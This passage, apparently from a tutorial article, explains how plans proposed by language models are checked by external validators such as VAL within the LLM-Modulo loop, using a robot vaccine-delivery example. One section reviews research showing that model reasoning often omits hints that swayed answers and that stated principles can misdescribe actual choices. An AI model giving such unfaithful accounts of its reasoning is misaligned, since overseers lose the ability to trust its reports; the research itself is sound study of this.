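# Verifier-grounded explanations in language-model planning loops

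## How a language model's plan is checked from outside

A verifier-grounded explanation is an account of a plan that bases its claims on the record of a program that has checked the plan. Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Traditional planning programs search for these actions step by step. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a plan directly from a request in English and explain why it will work, but neither the plan nor the explanation is guaranteed to be correct. Some systems therefore have the language model propose a plan and a separate program, the *checker*, test it. The checker's record shows which conditions held, which failed, and whether the plan reached its goal. An explanation can draw on this record, but what it can truthfully claim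 depends on what the checker tested.

### States, actions and valid plans

An office, a storeroom and a clinic are in a row. A robot with one hand is in the office and has to bring a box of vaccine from the storeroom to the clinic. The door between the office and the storeroom is open, but the one between the storeroom and the clinic is closed.

A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Planning systems usually treat any fact missing from the set as false, so the set doesn't have to list what is false. The starting state here has four facts: the robot is in the office, the box is in the storeroom, the office–storeroom door is open, and the robot's hand is empty. The clinic door counts as closed because the set doesn't include a fact that it is open. The set can leave out which rooms each door joins because that never changes. A *goal* is a condition that the last state has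 to meet, in this case that the box is in the clinic. This goal doesn't depend on where the robot ends up or whether it leaves the doors open.

An *action* turns one state into another. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and its *effects* are the facts that it makes true or false. The *action model* is the formal description of all the available actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. The robot has four:

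| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the next room | The robot is in the first room; the door between the two rooms is open | The robot is in the second room | The robot is in the first room |
| Open a door | The robot is in a room beside the door; its hand is empty | The door is open | (nothing) |
| Pick up the box | The robot and the box are in the same room; the hand is empty | The robot is holding the box | The hand is empty; the box is in that room |
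| Put down the box | The robot is in the room; it is holding the box | The box is in that room; the hand is empty | The robot is holding the box |

Under the table's convention, the box is not in any room while the robot is holding it, so carrying it into the clinic does not satisfy the goal until the robot puts it down there.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the starting state to the goal. The obvious one is to go to the storeroom, pick up the box, open the clinic door, walk through and put the box down. It reads perfectly well and it fails at the third step, because opening a door needs an empty hand and the box is in it. Call this the box-first plan. The door-first plan has the same five actions with two of them swapped:

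1. Move from the office to the storeroom.
2. Open the storeroom–clinic door.
3. Pick up the box.
4. Move from the storeroom to the clinic.
5. Put down the box.

The preconditions of every action now hold, and the box is in the clinic after the fifth action. A plan with both properties is *valid*.

In symbols, a planning problem consists of a set of possible facts, a set of actions, a starting state $I$ and a goal $G$. Each action $a$ has a precondition $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, a set $\mathrm{add}(a)$ of facts that it makes true and a set $\mathrm{del}(a)$ of facts that it makes false. Write $s \models \varphi$ when condition $\varphi$ holds in state $s$. A plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ produces a series of states, starting from $s_0 = I$, by the rule

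$$s_i = (s_{i-1} \setminus \mathrm{del}(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a_i)$$

In words: take the previous state, strike out what the action makes false, then add what it makes true. The plan is valid if and only if

$$s_{i-1} \models \mathrm{pre}(a_i) \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n, \quad \text{and} \quad s_n \models G$$

For the box-first plan, $s_2$ contains three facts: the robot is in the storeroom, it is holding the box, and the office–storeroom door is open. "The hand is empty" is not among them, so $s_2 \not\models \mathrm{pre}(a_3)$ and the plan is invalid regardless of the later steps. A plan is also invalid if every action is possible but the goal is unmet at the end, which happens if the robot follows the door-first plan but stops after step 4.

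Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, give the corresponding definition for actions that take time and can overlap. It also requires that some conditions hold throughout an action (their example is an elevator door that must stay closed while the elevator moves) and that actions happening at the same instant not interfere with one another, for example by one deleting a fact that the other requires. The robot does one thing at a time, so the simpler definition is enough.

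### PDDL and VAL

A program can test all this only if someone has written the action model, the starting state and the goal in a form that it can read. The usual form is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that different planners could compete on the same problems at the International Planning Competition. Its core descends from the language of STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at SRI International in 1971. A PDDL description comes in two parts. The *domain* holds what is common to every problem of a kind, chiefly the actions. The *problem* holds the objects, the starting state and the goal of one particular case. In the domain for the robot, picking up the box looks like this:

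```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?room)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?room)
                     (box-at ?room)
                     (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding-box)
               (not (box-at ?room))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The question mark makes `?room` a variable that the planner fills in, so one entry covers picking up the box in any room.

A *validator* is a checker that steps through a plan under an action model and tests every precondition and the goal. The standard validator for PDDL is VAL, which takes a domain, a problem and one or more plans. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) uses VAL to grade plans. It describes VAL as first testing whether each action can run, given the preconditions in the files, and, if so, then testing whether the final state matches the goal. A plan that fails either test is incorrect.

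In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) explain that they wrote the program for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the entrants. They also wanted it to settle what PDDL means. Few people read a formal semantics in full, and a planner's own proof of correctness is only as reliable as its builders' understanding of the language. Anyone unsure how to interpret PDDL could run a small plan through VAL and see whether it was accepted.

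Without options, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. Howey and colleagues found this of little use to human planners, and even a report of which action failed leaves much to guess when the precondition is long. They give the example of a large factory machine whose start action has a complicated precondition that fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. So they added repair advice. For each failed precondition, VAL goes through the logical formula and keeps only the parts that are false in the current state. The advice is to make all of these parts true if they are joined by "and", or any one of them if they are joined by "or". For the box-first plan, the only advice would be that the hand must be empty before step 3.

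King's College London's web page for the tool, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, gives an example in which an unsatisfied condition can be repaired in two ways. Bob can read a book if he has it and it is open, or if it is not worth reading. He has the book, but it is closed and worth reading. VAL's advice is to make it true that the book is open or false that it is worth reading. Either change would satisfy the condition, though a person would be unlikely to pick the second. The advice covers which facts need to change, but generally not which actions could change them or what else those actions might disrupt.

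VAL handles more than the robot needs, including quantities that change continuously. Howey and colleagues used it on operations planning for Beagle 2, a Mars lander, where the battery charge had to stay above a minimum while solar panels charged the battery and several activities drained it. VAL has to solve differential equations and then check that the charge never falls below the minimum between two checkpoints. As before, it checks a series of states, which Howey and colleagues call the *trace* of the plan, against conditions that those states must meet. A plan whose actions can all run has exactly one trace.

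Checking a plan is usually far easier than finding one. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Checking an $n$-step plan takes $n$ tests of preconditions and one test of the goal. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) relies on this difference because its method runs a PDDL validator repeatedly inside a statistical sampling procedure, which would be impractical if each check took as long as planning from scratch. A system that generates plans with a language model and checks them with a validator relies on the same difference.

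### The LLM-Modulo loop

The best-known design of this sort is *LLM-Modulo*, an architecture in which a language model proposes plans and external checkers accept or reject them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Position*, arguing that language models cannot plan or verify plans by themselves but are very good at producing ideas. The first claim is disputed. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls the planning capabilities of language models "contested", but still adopts the LLM-Modulo view of the models as approximate sources of knowledge whose proposals need an outside check. Even without the first claim, the architecture makes sense as long as a language model's plans are sometimes wrong and their wording doesn't show which ones.

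The loop starts with the language model writing a candidate plan from a description of the problem. Suppose the robot's first candidate is the box-first plan without its last step: go to the storeroom, take the box, open the clinic door, and go through.

The plan must next be reformatted, because the checkers, which LLM-Modulo calls *critics*, mostly take specialized notations that differ from one critic to another. VAL needs a list of PDDL actions; another critic may need a timeline, or a chart of which step supplies what to which later step. Kambhampati and colleagues attach a "reformulator" to each critic and give most of the work to a language model, since language models are good at changing formats. A further critic can test the syntax of the result. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which builds the loop for travel and calendar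 problems, runs such a format critic first. For travel plans, it tests whether the language model's answer is readable as structured data with every required field present. An answer that fails goes back to the language model before any other critic checks it.

A well-formed plan then goes to the remaining critics, which are either hard or soft. *Hard critics* test correctness by checking that each action's preconditions are met, the timing is consistent, and the plan stays within its resources. VAL can do this for PDDL problems, and a simulator can do it in other settings. *Soft critics* assess qualities such as style, fit with the user's preferences, and whether an onlooker would understand the plan. A language model may serve as a soft critic, but Kambhampati and colleagues do not accept one as a hard critic when the loop is meant to guarantee correctness.

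The hard critics can be quite simple programs. Gundawar and colleagues use three to check plans for trips through several European cities. One compares the length of each stay with the request, another looks up whether every leg has a direct flight, and the third checks whether the traveler is in the right city on the day of a wedding or a meeting with friends.

In the original design, a plan that satisfies at least all the hard critics goes to the user or to whatever will execute it. Otherwise the critics send objections, which Kambhampati and colleagues divide into three levels of detail. The least detailed objection rejects the plan without giving a reason, the next names one error, and the most detailed names every error. For the robot's candidate plan, an objection at the middle level might be "step 3 needs an empty hand".

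For the same plan and action model, the full list of faults depends on what the checker does after a step fails. A checker that stops at step 3 reports nothing about step 4 or the goal. VAL has an option to continue past an unmet precondition, though the plan still counts as failed. A checker that continues needs a convention for what the failed step did. If it treats the door as open, it finds two faults, the full hand at step 3 and the box missing from the clinic at the end. If it treats the door as still closed, step 4 fails as well.

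Critics can also be *constructive*, suggesting a change to the plan or a replacement for part of it. Here a constructive critic might propose opening the door before picking up the box. That goes further than VAL's usual repair advice, which for the same fault identifies only the fact that has to change. Kambhampati and colleagues say a constructive critic can be built on a partial planner that works on the action model or a simplified version of it.

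A component called the meta controller pools the objections and turns them into the next prompt. It may take the critics in rotation, have a language model summarize their objections, or word the prompt to steer the next attempt toward a different region of possible plans. In the version by Gundawar and colleagues, the new prompt contains the original request, the language model's previous answer and the collected objections. One such prompt includes the objections that the plan breaks the minimum-nights rule of a lodging in Myrtle Beach and that the breakfast on day 3 is invalid or missing from the data. The language model then writes a new candidate for the critics to check. The loop ends when all the critics approve, which is a stricter condition than in the original version, or when it reaches its limit of ten rounds.

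People contribute at two points, both outside the loop. Once per domain, a language model drafts the action model, which lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and an expert corrects and approves it. For the robot, this is when someone has to include the rule that opening a door requires a free hand. Once per problem, the end user helps complete the request, because people leave things out when they describe what they want. After that, the critics are responsible for finding faults in the plan.

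Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting partly because it would take too much of people's time and partly because of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that a person who can tell right answers from wrong ones, and who keeps prompting until a right one appears, is steering the language model, even without intending to. The credit for the final plan then belongs to the person, and the method doesn't help anyone who couldn't have judged the plan themselves. An automatic critic also steers the model, but its requirements are written down and stay the same from one attempt to the next.

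The name "LLM-modulo" is now also used more loosely. *SokoBench* (2026), a test built on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, applies it to a condition in which the language model writes the PDDL problem but proposes no plan. A parser checks that the problem is well-formed, and a conventional planner finds the solution. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish their design from this use of a language model as a front end to a solver. They concede that a solver is far more efficient when it can handle the problem. They prefer critics because a solver restricts which problems one can pose to it, whereas critics are easier to combine, since each checks its own requirement.

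### Soundness and completeness

A checker can go wrong in two directions. It can pass a plan that it should have rejected, or reject one that it should have passed. Let $R$ be the set of plans that meet the requirements the checker is set to check. The checker is *sound* if it never passes a plan that breaks one of them, and *complete* if it never rejects a plan that meets them all:

$$\text{sound: } \ \text{pass}(\pi) \Rightarrow \pi \in R \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } \ \pi \in R \Rightarrow \text{pass}(\pi)$$

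Soundness and completeness are independent, since a program can be sound but incomplete if it rejects everything, or complete but unsound if it passes everything. Kambhampati reports that language models of 2023 accepted incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones when they checked their own work, which is the main reason his design has an external critic.

Well-regarded checkers can also be incomplete, meaning that they reject some valid plans. Gundawar and colleagues used the scoring code of a calendar-scheduling benchmark as a critic and found that it compared each answer with a single stored solution. Some of the problems had several valid solutions, so the code would have rejected meetings that suited everyone, and they rewrote it. VAL treats actions as simultaneous if their start times differ by less than a set tolerance, and Abdulaziz and Koller point out that too large a tolerance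 makes it reject otherwise valid plans.

A validator is trusted partly because it should be simpler than a planner and so easier to inspect. They argue that VAL, which is written in C++ for a complicated language, has lost much of that advantage. So they defined the meaning of timed PDDL plans in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows, and used it to prove that their own validator accepts a plan if and only if the plan is valid by that definition. This makes the validator sound and complete, although they acknowledge that the part that reads the PDDL files is unproven. On the competition problems they tried, VAL and the proven validator gave the same result every time.

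A planning loop is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Even a perfect checker can't guarantee this, because it can only judge the plans it receives. Kambhampati and colleagues write that the loop's completeness depends on the language model's ability to generate all the potentially relevant candidates. If the language model keeps offering the box-first plan in new wording, VAL will correctly reject it ten times and the loop will stop without a plan, although a five-step solution exists. An empty result is therefore no evidence that the task is impossible. The meta controller tries to address this weakness by varying the prompts, but experiments are needed to determine how much the feedback helps in practice.

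Soundness behaves differently, since the loop inherits it from the hard critics. If critic $j$ is sound for its requirements $R_j$, then any plan that gets past all $k$ of them satisfies

$$\pi \in R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_k$$

The guarantee holds however the language model arrived at the plan. With a poor language model, the loop returns fewer plans, but those it returns carry the same guarantee. The soft critics add nothing to it. Gundawar and colleagues write that every output of their system is "guaranteed correct", on the condition that the language model works with "a complete set of sound verifiers". The set is complete if every requirement that matters has a critic. No single critic can ensure this, and neither can a proof that each critic is sound. Kambhampati and colleagues use a more modest phrase when they compare the loop with the planning of NASA missions, where each human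 or automated critic can at best issue a "no objection" certificate, which clears the plan only from that critic's point of view.

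## Explanations drawn from a check and explanations told by the model

After a plan passes its critics, someone usually wants a plain-English explanation of it. The system can ask the language model to explain the plan, or it can take the facts from the checker's record. *Narration* is a language model's account of a plan, written without using a checker's record. A *grounded claim* is a statement in an explanation that a reader can trace to a particular entry in that record.

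An explanation drawn from a check and one told by the model can match word for word. The sentence "the robot's hand is empty when it opens the clinic door" is narration if the language model wrote it from the plan alone, and a grounded claim if it reports the entry in which the validator tested that precondition before step 2. Readers can't tell which it is from the wording, because the difference lies in where the sentence came from. Narration can still be true, but that depends on the language model having got it right.

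### Four questions about a plan

Someone looking at the door-first plan might ask whether the robot can carry out every step, whether the box ends up in the clinic, what a particular step is for, or why the system proposed this plan.

The validator tests whether the steps can run and whether the plan reaches the goal, and it records the results. Both results depend on the action model. If the real clinic door has a lock but the action model doesn't include locks, the record will still show that the robot can open the door.

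Working out what a step is for requires comparing entries. Step 4 requires the clinic door to be open. The door starts closed and only step 2 opens it, so step 2 is there to let the robot through at step 4. If the plan also had the robot turn round in the storeroom and open the office door again, VAL would still pass it, because the robot would be beside the door with an empty hand. But neither the goal nor any later step requires that door, so the true explanation of the extra step would be that nothing in the plan depends on it.

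The record doesn't show why the system proposed the plan. A validator's record $r$ depends on the action model $D$, the starting state $I$, the goal $G$ and the plan $\pi$:

$$r = V(D, I, G, \pi)$$

The right-hand side contains no information about what produced the plan. The record would be the same whether the door-first plan came from a language model, a conventional planner or a person. The record can therefore supply a *justification*, meaning facts that make the plan a good one, but not the *cause* of the choice, meaning whatever led the language model to write this plan and not another.

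In a later position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 psychology article by Nisbett and Wilson for the point that people's after-the-fact explanations are meant to teach or convince a listener, and may reveal little about the thinking itself. They distinguish these explanations from the text a language model writes on the way to an answer, but argue that users shouldn't assume that text shows how the model reached the answer either.

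When a conventional planner finds the plan, as in SokoBench, a log of its search shows how the plan came about. In LLM-Modulo, the language model produces the plan before it is checked, so a record of the check doesn't show how the model produced it.

### The case for grounding

The argument for preferring grounded claims is that nothing in the way a language model produces text stops it from writing that the robot's hand is empty when it is full, whereas the facts constrain a checker's record. VAL works out the state before it tests the precondition, so it will not report an empty hand before step 3 of the box-first plan unless it has a bug. A claim traced to the record therefore deserves more credence than the same claim in a narration.

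The premise about narration is ambiguous. The argument requires only that no mechanism guarantees a match between the model's narration and the facts. The premise could also mean that the two are unrelated, which is false. Experiments are needed to determine how closely they match in practice.

#### Correct plans with incorrect reasoning

Many language models now write a long intermediate text, often called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) urges researchers to judge the validity of this text separately from the correctness of the answer, since a model can reach the right answer through a shortcut or a faulty step. Validity is hard to judge in pages of imprecise English. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on a task where a program could check every line.

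The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a log of an A\* search for the path, and the path itself. A\*, a standard search method, always picks the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left to explore next. At test time, the language model had to write a log and then a path. One program checked the path. Another replayed the log and rejected it if, for instance, it included exploring a wall or led to a different path from the one the model gave.

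Valmeekam and colleagues trained one language model on mazes without loops and another on cave-like mazes with loops. On the kind of maze each had trained on, 97.7% of the first model's correct paths came with a valid log, as did 81.1% of the second's. But in a separate test with mazes that needed longer logs than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct paths had a valid log.

They then paired every training maze with another maze's log, so the logs had the right form but were unrelated to the problem. The language model trained this way on mazes without loops solved 83.3% of them, though none of its logs were valid. The model trained on correct logs solved 79.9%, and one trained without logs solved 10%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the cave-trained model's success rate on mazes without loops from 40.8% to 63.7%, but its share of valid logs fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.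 The other model's share stayed at about 97% or 98%.

The models are tiny and write in an artificial notation, and the standard is strict, since one bad line invalidates a log that may run to thousands of symbols. The experiment therefore can't give an error rate for a commercial chatbot explaining a robot's errand, but it does show that a plan can work even when the reasoning that came with it is unsound.

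#### What reasoning text leaves out

A larger group of studies looks at omissions. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the language model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The best-known study is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Anthropic researchers in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models.

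Young used 498 questions and six types of hint, including a user's suggested answer and information that the model shouldn't have had. Across 41,832 runs, models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young applied three automatic methods of deciding this to the same 10,276 cases and found overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. The range between models is much wider than that, so the finding that they differ probably holds, but the exact figure for any one model may be unreliable.

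An explanation written for the user can omit more than the reasoning text does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning text with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a language model had followed a misleading hint. More than half of the visible answers didn't mention the hint, and in 11.8% of cases neither the reasoning text nor the answer did. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that sentences planted in a model's reasoning text reliably changed its answers, but its explanations rarely mentioned those sentences.

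Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. In a planning loop, a critic's objection is a helpful hint. If the pattern carries over, a language model that fixes its plan after an objection may well explain the new plan without mentioning the objection.

#### Stronger models

One could object that as language models improve, they will explain their decisions correctly most of the time. Hint studies are a poor test of this because they need a model that falls for hints, and stronger models do so less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that does not have this requirement. It is based on the premise that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an outsider predict what the same model will do in a similar case.

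They put 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions to 18 language models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether he has heart disease; the paired question changes one or two details. Five other language models then predicted the answer to the paired question, once with the original explanation and once without it. If $A_1$ is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation and $A_0$ their accuracy without it, the score is

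$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain would be a third.

All 18 models had positive gains, ranging from 11% to 36.5%. Their explanations also beat those that other language models wrote for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. This small but consistent advantage suggests that a language model has some information about itself that other models lack. However, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, with rates of 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Among the proprietary models, larger models did not have clearly higher gains.

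Evidence on newer systems is mixed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what the leading developers had published up to October 2026. Anthropic's documents still report unfaithful reasoning, though its internal tests show less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's document for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's reasoning text is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. No leading developer publishes results from tests covering all the known ways reasoning text can mislead.

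The reply is partly right, because narration from a current language model is useful evidence. But the case for grounding holds as long as narration is sometimes wrong and nothing in the wording shows when. Narration from the best models of early 2026 is wrong 6% to 8% of the time, which is enough. Mayne and colleagues also warn that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

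They measured whether explanations reveal how a language model decides. A validation trace (the step-by-step record of a check) contains nothing about that, so the model's own account, even if imperfect, is better evidence of why the system proposed a plan than any such trace.

#### What constrains the record

A validator checks a plan only against the action model and starting state that someone wrote down, not against the actual building. If the person who wrote the action model forgot that opening a door takes a free hand, the plan to pick up the box first passes, and the record correctly shows that every listed precondition was satisfied. A language model trained on a lot of text about robots might produce an explanation that mentions the robot's full hand. The model's explanation would then be right on that point, while one drawn from the record would mislead anyone who took it to be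 about the real door.

The premise also depends on the kind of checker. A second language model used as a judge leaves a record too, but it generates that record the same way a model generates narration. Tracing a claim to such a record shows little more than which model made the claim.

A validator's record deserves more credence than a language model's narration on what holds in a plan under a given action model. For claims about the world, the comparison also depends on how accurately the action model describes it.

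### A valid plan with a bad reason, and a true account without a check

Suppose the language model proposes the door-first plan and writes in its chain of thought that the robot should open the clinic door early because the door locks itself as soon as anyone lifts the vaccine. Nothing in the task suggests such a lock, but the plan is still valid, and VAL accepts it.

A grounded explanation can show that opening the door works at step 2 because the robot's hand is still empty, but not that the system put the door first because the hand would be full later. The second claim is about why the system chose that order, and as far as anyone can tell, the empty hand played no part in the choice. The two claims are easy to confuse, since "because" can introduce either a fact that makes a plan work or a consideration that led someone to choose it.

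The bad reason does no harm in this delivery, but if someone relies on the language model again, the same belief about locks could produce a wasteful or wrong plan in the next building. The record of the successful plan would contain no sign of the problem. Checking more plans would catch the wrong ones but would not explain why the model produced them.

To find out what drives a choice, someone has to change the situation and see whether the choice changes. Mayne and colleagues describe a moral dilemma in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, which showed that it wasn't following its stated principle. Neither choice alone would have shown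 this, because each fits some respectable principle, and a checker that tested only the number of deaths would have passed both.

In the opposite case, a language model writes that the robot opens the clinic door first because opening it takes a free hand and the robot will soon be holding the box. This correctly describes how the plan works, but nobody has run a check. A grounded explanation might contain the same facts in the same order, so a check would not make the account any truer.

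A reader who receives twenty such accounts, one of them for the box-first plan, can't pick out the bad one because it reads as smoothly as the rest. If an account points to entries in a record, the reader or a program can check the claim about the hand against those entries.

A system can also check the explanation afterward, by letting the language model narrate freely, running the validator, and keeping the statements that match an entry. For example, "The hand is empty at step 2" would become a grounded claim. The action model does not represent safety, so the system should drop a sentence like "This is the safest route" or mark it as the language model's opinion.

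### What people ask

A true list of preconditions may still be a poor answer. Someone who asks why the robot is carrying vaccine through a storeroom probably doesn't want to hear that the door between the office and the storeroom was open.

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots doing chores, such as making a bed or cleaning the dishes, and asked what questions the robot should be able to answer about its behavior. The participants wrote 1,893 questions and rated the importance of each. The most common type, at 21.4%, was about details of how the robot carried out the task, and another 12.6% were about its capabilities.

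The questions that people rated most important were less frequent. They were about how the robot would handle a hypothetical difficulty and how it makes sure its actions are correct. Why-questions, the usual subject of research on explanation, had the second-lowest average importance. The ratings came from paid volunteers responding to clips that averaged about 35 seconds, with nothing at stake, so the ranking might differ among people who own the robot and have just found something broken. Still, the ranking is a reason not to assume that every explanation must answer "why?".

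A check covers more of the questions on this list than the objection suggests. "How do you make sure your actions are correct?" is almost a request to describe the check. Someone can also answer many hypothetical questions by editing the starting state and running the validator again. For example, if the office–storeroom door were closed, the door-first plan would fail at step 1. The user learns that the plan would fail, but not what the robot would do instead. Finding that out would require running the planning loop again with the new starting state.

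Other questions need records that a validator never produces. A validator examines a plan, not its execution, so logs of the robot's actions are needed to establish whether it really wiped the counter. Wachowiak and colleagues make a similar point about robots in general, that without relevant logs a language model may make up an answer to such a question. The objection is right that a grounded explanation can be true but useless. To avoid this, the system should first identify what the user is asking and which record, if any, holds the answer. If no record does, the explanation should state that the answer is unknown.

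### The log of rejected candidates

Besides the plan that passed, a planning loop can keep every earlier candidate and the objections it received. With this log, the system can answer the common question of why it didn't choose a different plan. For example, if a user asks why the robot doesn't pick up the box straight away, the system can explain that it tried that plan, which failed at step 3 because the robot needed an empty hand to open the clinic door.

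How much an explanation can include depends on how detailed the critic's objections are. If the critic only rejects the plan, an explanation can truthfully include only that the plan failed. If the critic names one fault, an explanation can repeat it but shouldn't present it as the only reason, since the plan might have had others. If the critic lists every fault, the explanation has to allow for what the critic assumed about each failed step.

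A pass is trustworthy if the checker is sound, and a rejection is trustworthy if the checker is complete. The calendar-scheduling code that Gundawar and colleagues had to rewrite was incomplete, so a log of its verdicts would have shown that the critic rejected a time, but not that the time didn't suit everyone.

Even with a sound and complete checker, the log covers only the candidates in it. The failure of the box-first plan doesn't show that every plan beginning the same way fails. It would be false to tell the user that the robot can't pick up the box before opening the clinic door, because the robot can go to the storeroom, pick up the box, put it down, open the door, pick the box up again and carry it through. This plan is inefficient but valid, and it repairs the rejected candidate by adding two actions.

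In symbols, with $R$ as before for the plans that meet the requirements, let $S$ be the set of all possible repairs of a candidate. After $k$ rejections, the log establishes

$$\pi_1 \notin R, \quad \pi_2 \notin R, \quad \dots, \quad \pi_k \notin R$$

while "no repair was possible" means that no member of $S$ is in $R$. The log proves this only if every member of $S$ is among the $k$ rejected plans. That hardly ever happens, since even this small robot can walk back and forth as often as it likes before doing anything useful. To show that a task is impossible, someone needs a different kind of evidence, such as a search that has covered every state the robot could reach.

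Early experiments with the loop show why a run of rejected plans doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a language model with VAL as its critic reached 82% correct within 15 rounds in Blocks World, a standard test about restacking blocks, but only about 10% in a version that disguised the names of the actions and objects. Disguising the names doesn't change which plans work, and Kambhampati notes that ordinary planners have no trouble with the disguised problems. For most of the disguised problems, then, the log would have correctly recorded that none of the fifteen candidates passed, even though a solution existed. The models date from 2023 and newer ones may well do better, but a better generator only makes such runs rarer.

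The log contains a candidate plan, an objection and another candidate. These are records of what passed between the programs, and their meaning doesn't depend on anything inside the language model. A writer may also be tempted to describe them as deliberation, in which the system considered picking up the box first and then realized that its hand would be full, but the log doesn't record that. It does bring an explanation a little closer to the cause of the proposal than a single validation trace does, because it shows what input the language model had when it wrote the plan. It doesn't show whether the objection made the difference, since the next candidate might have put the door first anyway. Running the loop several times without the objection would show how often that happens.

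## Building an explanation from a validation trace

The trace of the door-first plan shows that the clinic door is open when the robot walks through it. The system still has to connect that fact to step 2, where the robot opened the door. Such a connection is a *causal link*, a record that one step, or the starting situation, supplies a fact that a later step or the goal needs. Some planning programs build their plans out of causal links. A language model only writes a list of actions, but a program can calculate the links from a finished plan, as Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) note in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*. To answer a question about the plan, the system then has to choose the right links and put them into words.

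### Tests, links and threats

The procedure below assumes that every precondition is a list of facts that must all hold, as the robot's are.

```
state = starting state
for each step i of the plan:
    for each fact p that step i needs:
        if p is in state:
            supplier = latest earlier step that makes p true,
                       or the start if there is none
            record a pass and the link  supplier -> p -> i
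        otherwise:
            remover = latest earlier step that makes p false,
                      or "never true" if there is none
            record a failure (i, p, remover)
    if any test of step i failed, stop
    state = state without what step i makes false,
            plus what it makes true
test each goal fact the same way, with "goal" in place of i
for each link  supplier -> p -> user:
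    for every other step k that makes p false:
        record that k threatens the link
choose the entries that answer the question
put them into words
```

The rule for finding the supplier follows Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*. By their definition, a step establishes a fact for a later step if the fact is among its effects and no step in between makes it true or false. In symbols, the supplier of fact $p$ for step $i$ is

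$$\sigma(p,i) = \max\{\,k < i : p \in \mathrm{add}(a_k)\,\}$$

or the start, if no earlier step makes $p$ true. When the test of $p$ has passed, no step between the supplier and step $i$ can have made $p$ false, since $p$ would then be missing from the state.

A step *threatens* a link if it makes the linked fact false. In a plan that has passed, every such step comes before the supplier or after the step that uses the fact, and moving it between the two would break the plan. Seegebarth and colleagues record threats because a threat can be the only reason for putting two steps in a particular order.

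VAL provides most of the material for an explanation. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses VAL to find the first failing step and its unmet preconditions, and rebuilds the states from VAL's trace. Computing the links and threats requires a short extra program.

If a precondition joins facts with "or", the program has to record which of them held. Otherwise, the explanation may cite a fact that was false at the time. Quantities are harder to explain because they often have no single source. In VAL, for example, a battery's charging rate is the sum of the contributions from all the activities under way. A graph of the charge over time, which VAL can draw, is more useful than a link for explaining why the charge stayed high enough.

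### Two rejected plans

Suppose the loop rejects two plans for the vaccine delivery before it accepts one. The language model's first candidate, the no-door plan, leaves out opening the clinic door. Its four steps are to go to the storeroom, pick up the box, walk into the clinic, and put the box down. The first two steps pass. At step 3 the program checks for the fact that the clinic door is open and doesn't find it. No earlier step made that fact false, so it was never true.

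The next candidate is the box-first plan, which also fails at step 3. Here the missing fact is that the hand is empty. It was true at the start, and step 2 made it false.

A failure explanation needs the step, the missing fact, and what happened to that fact:

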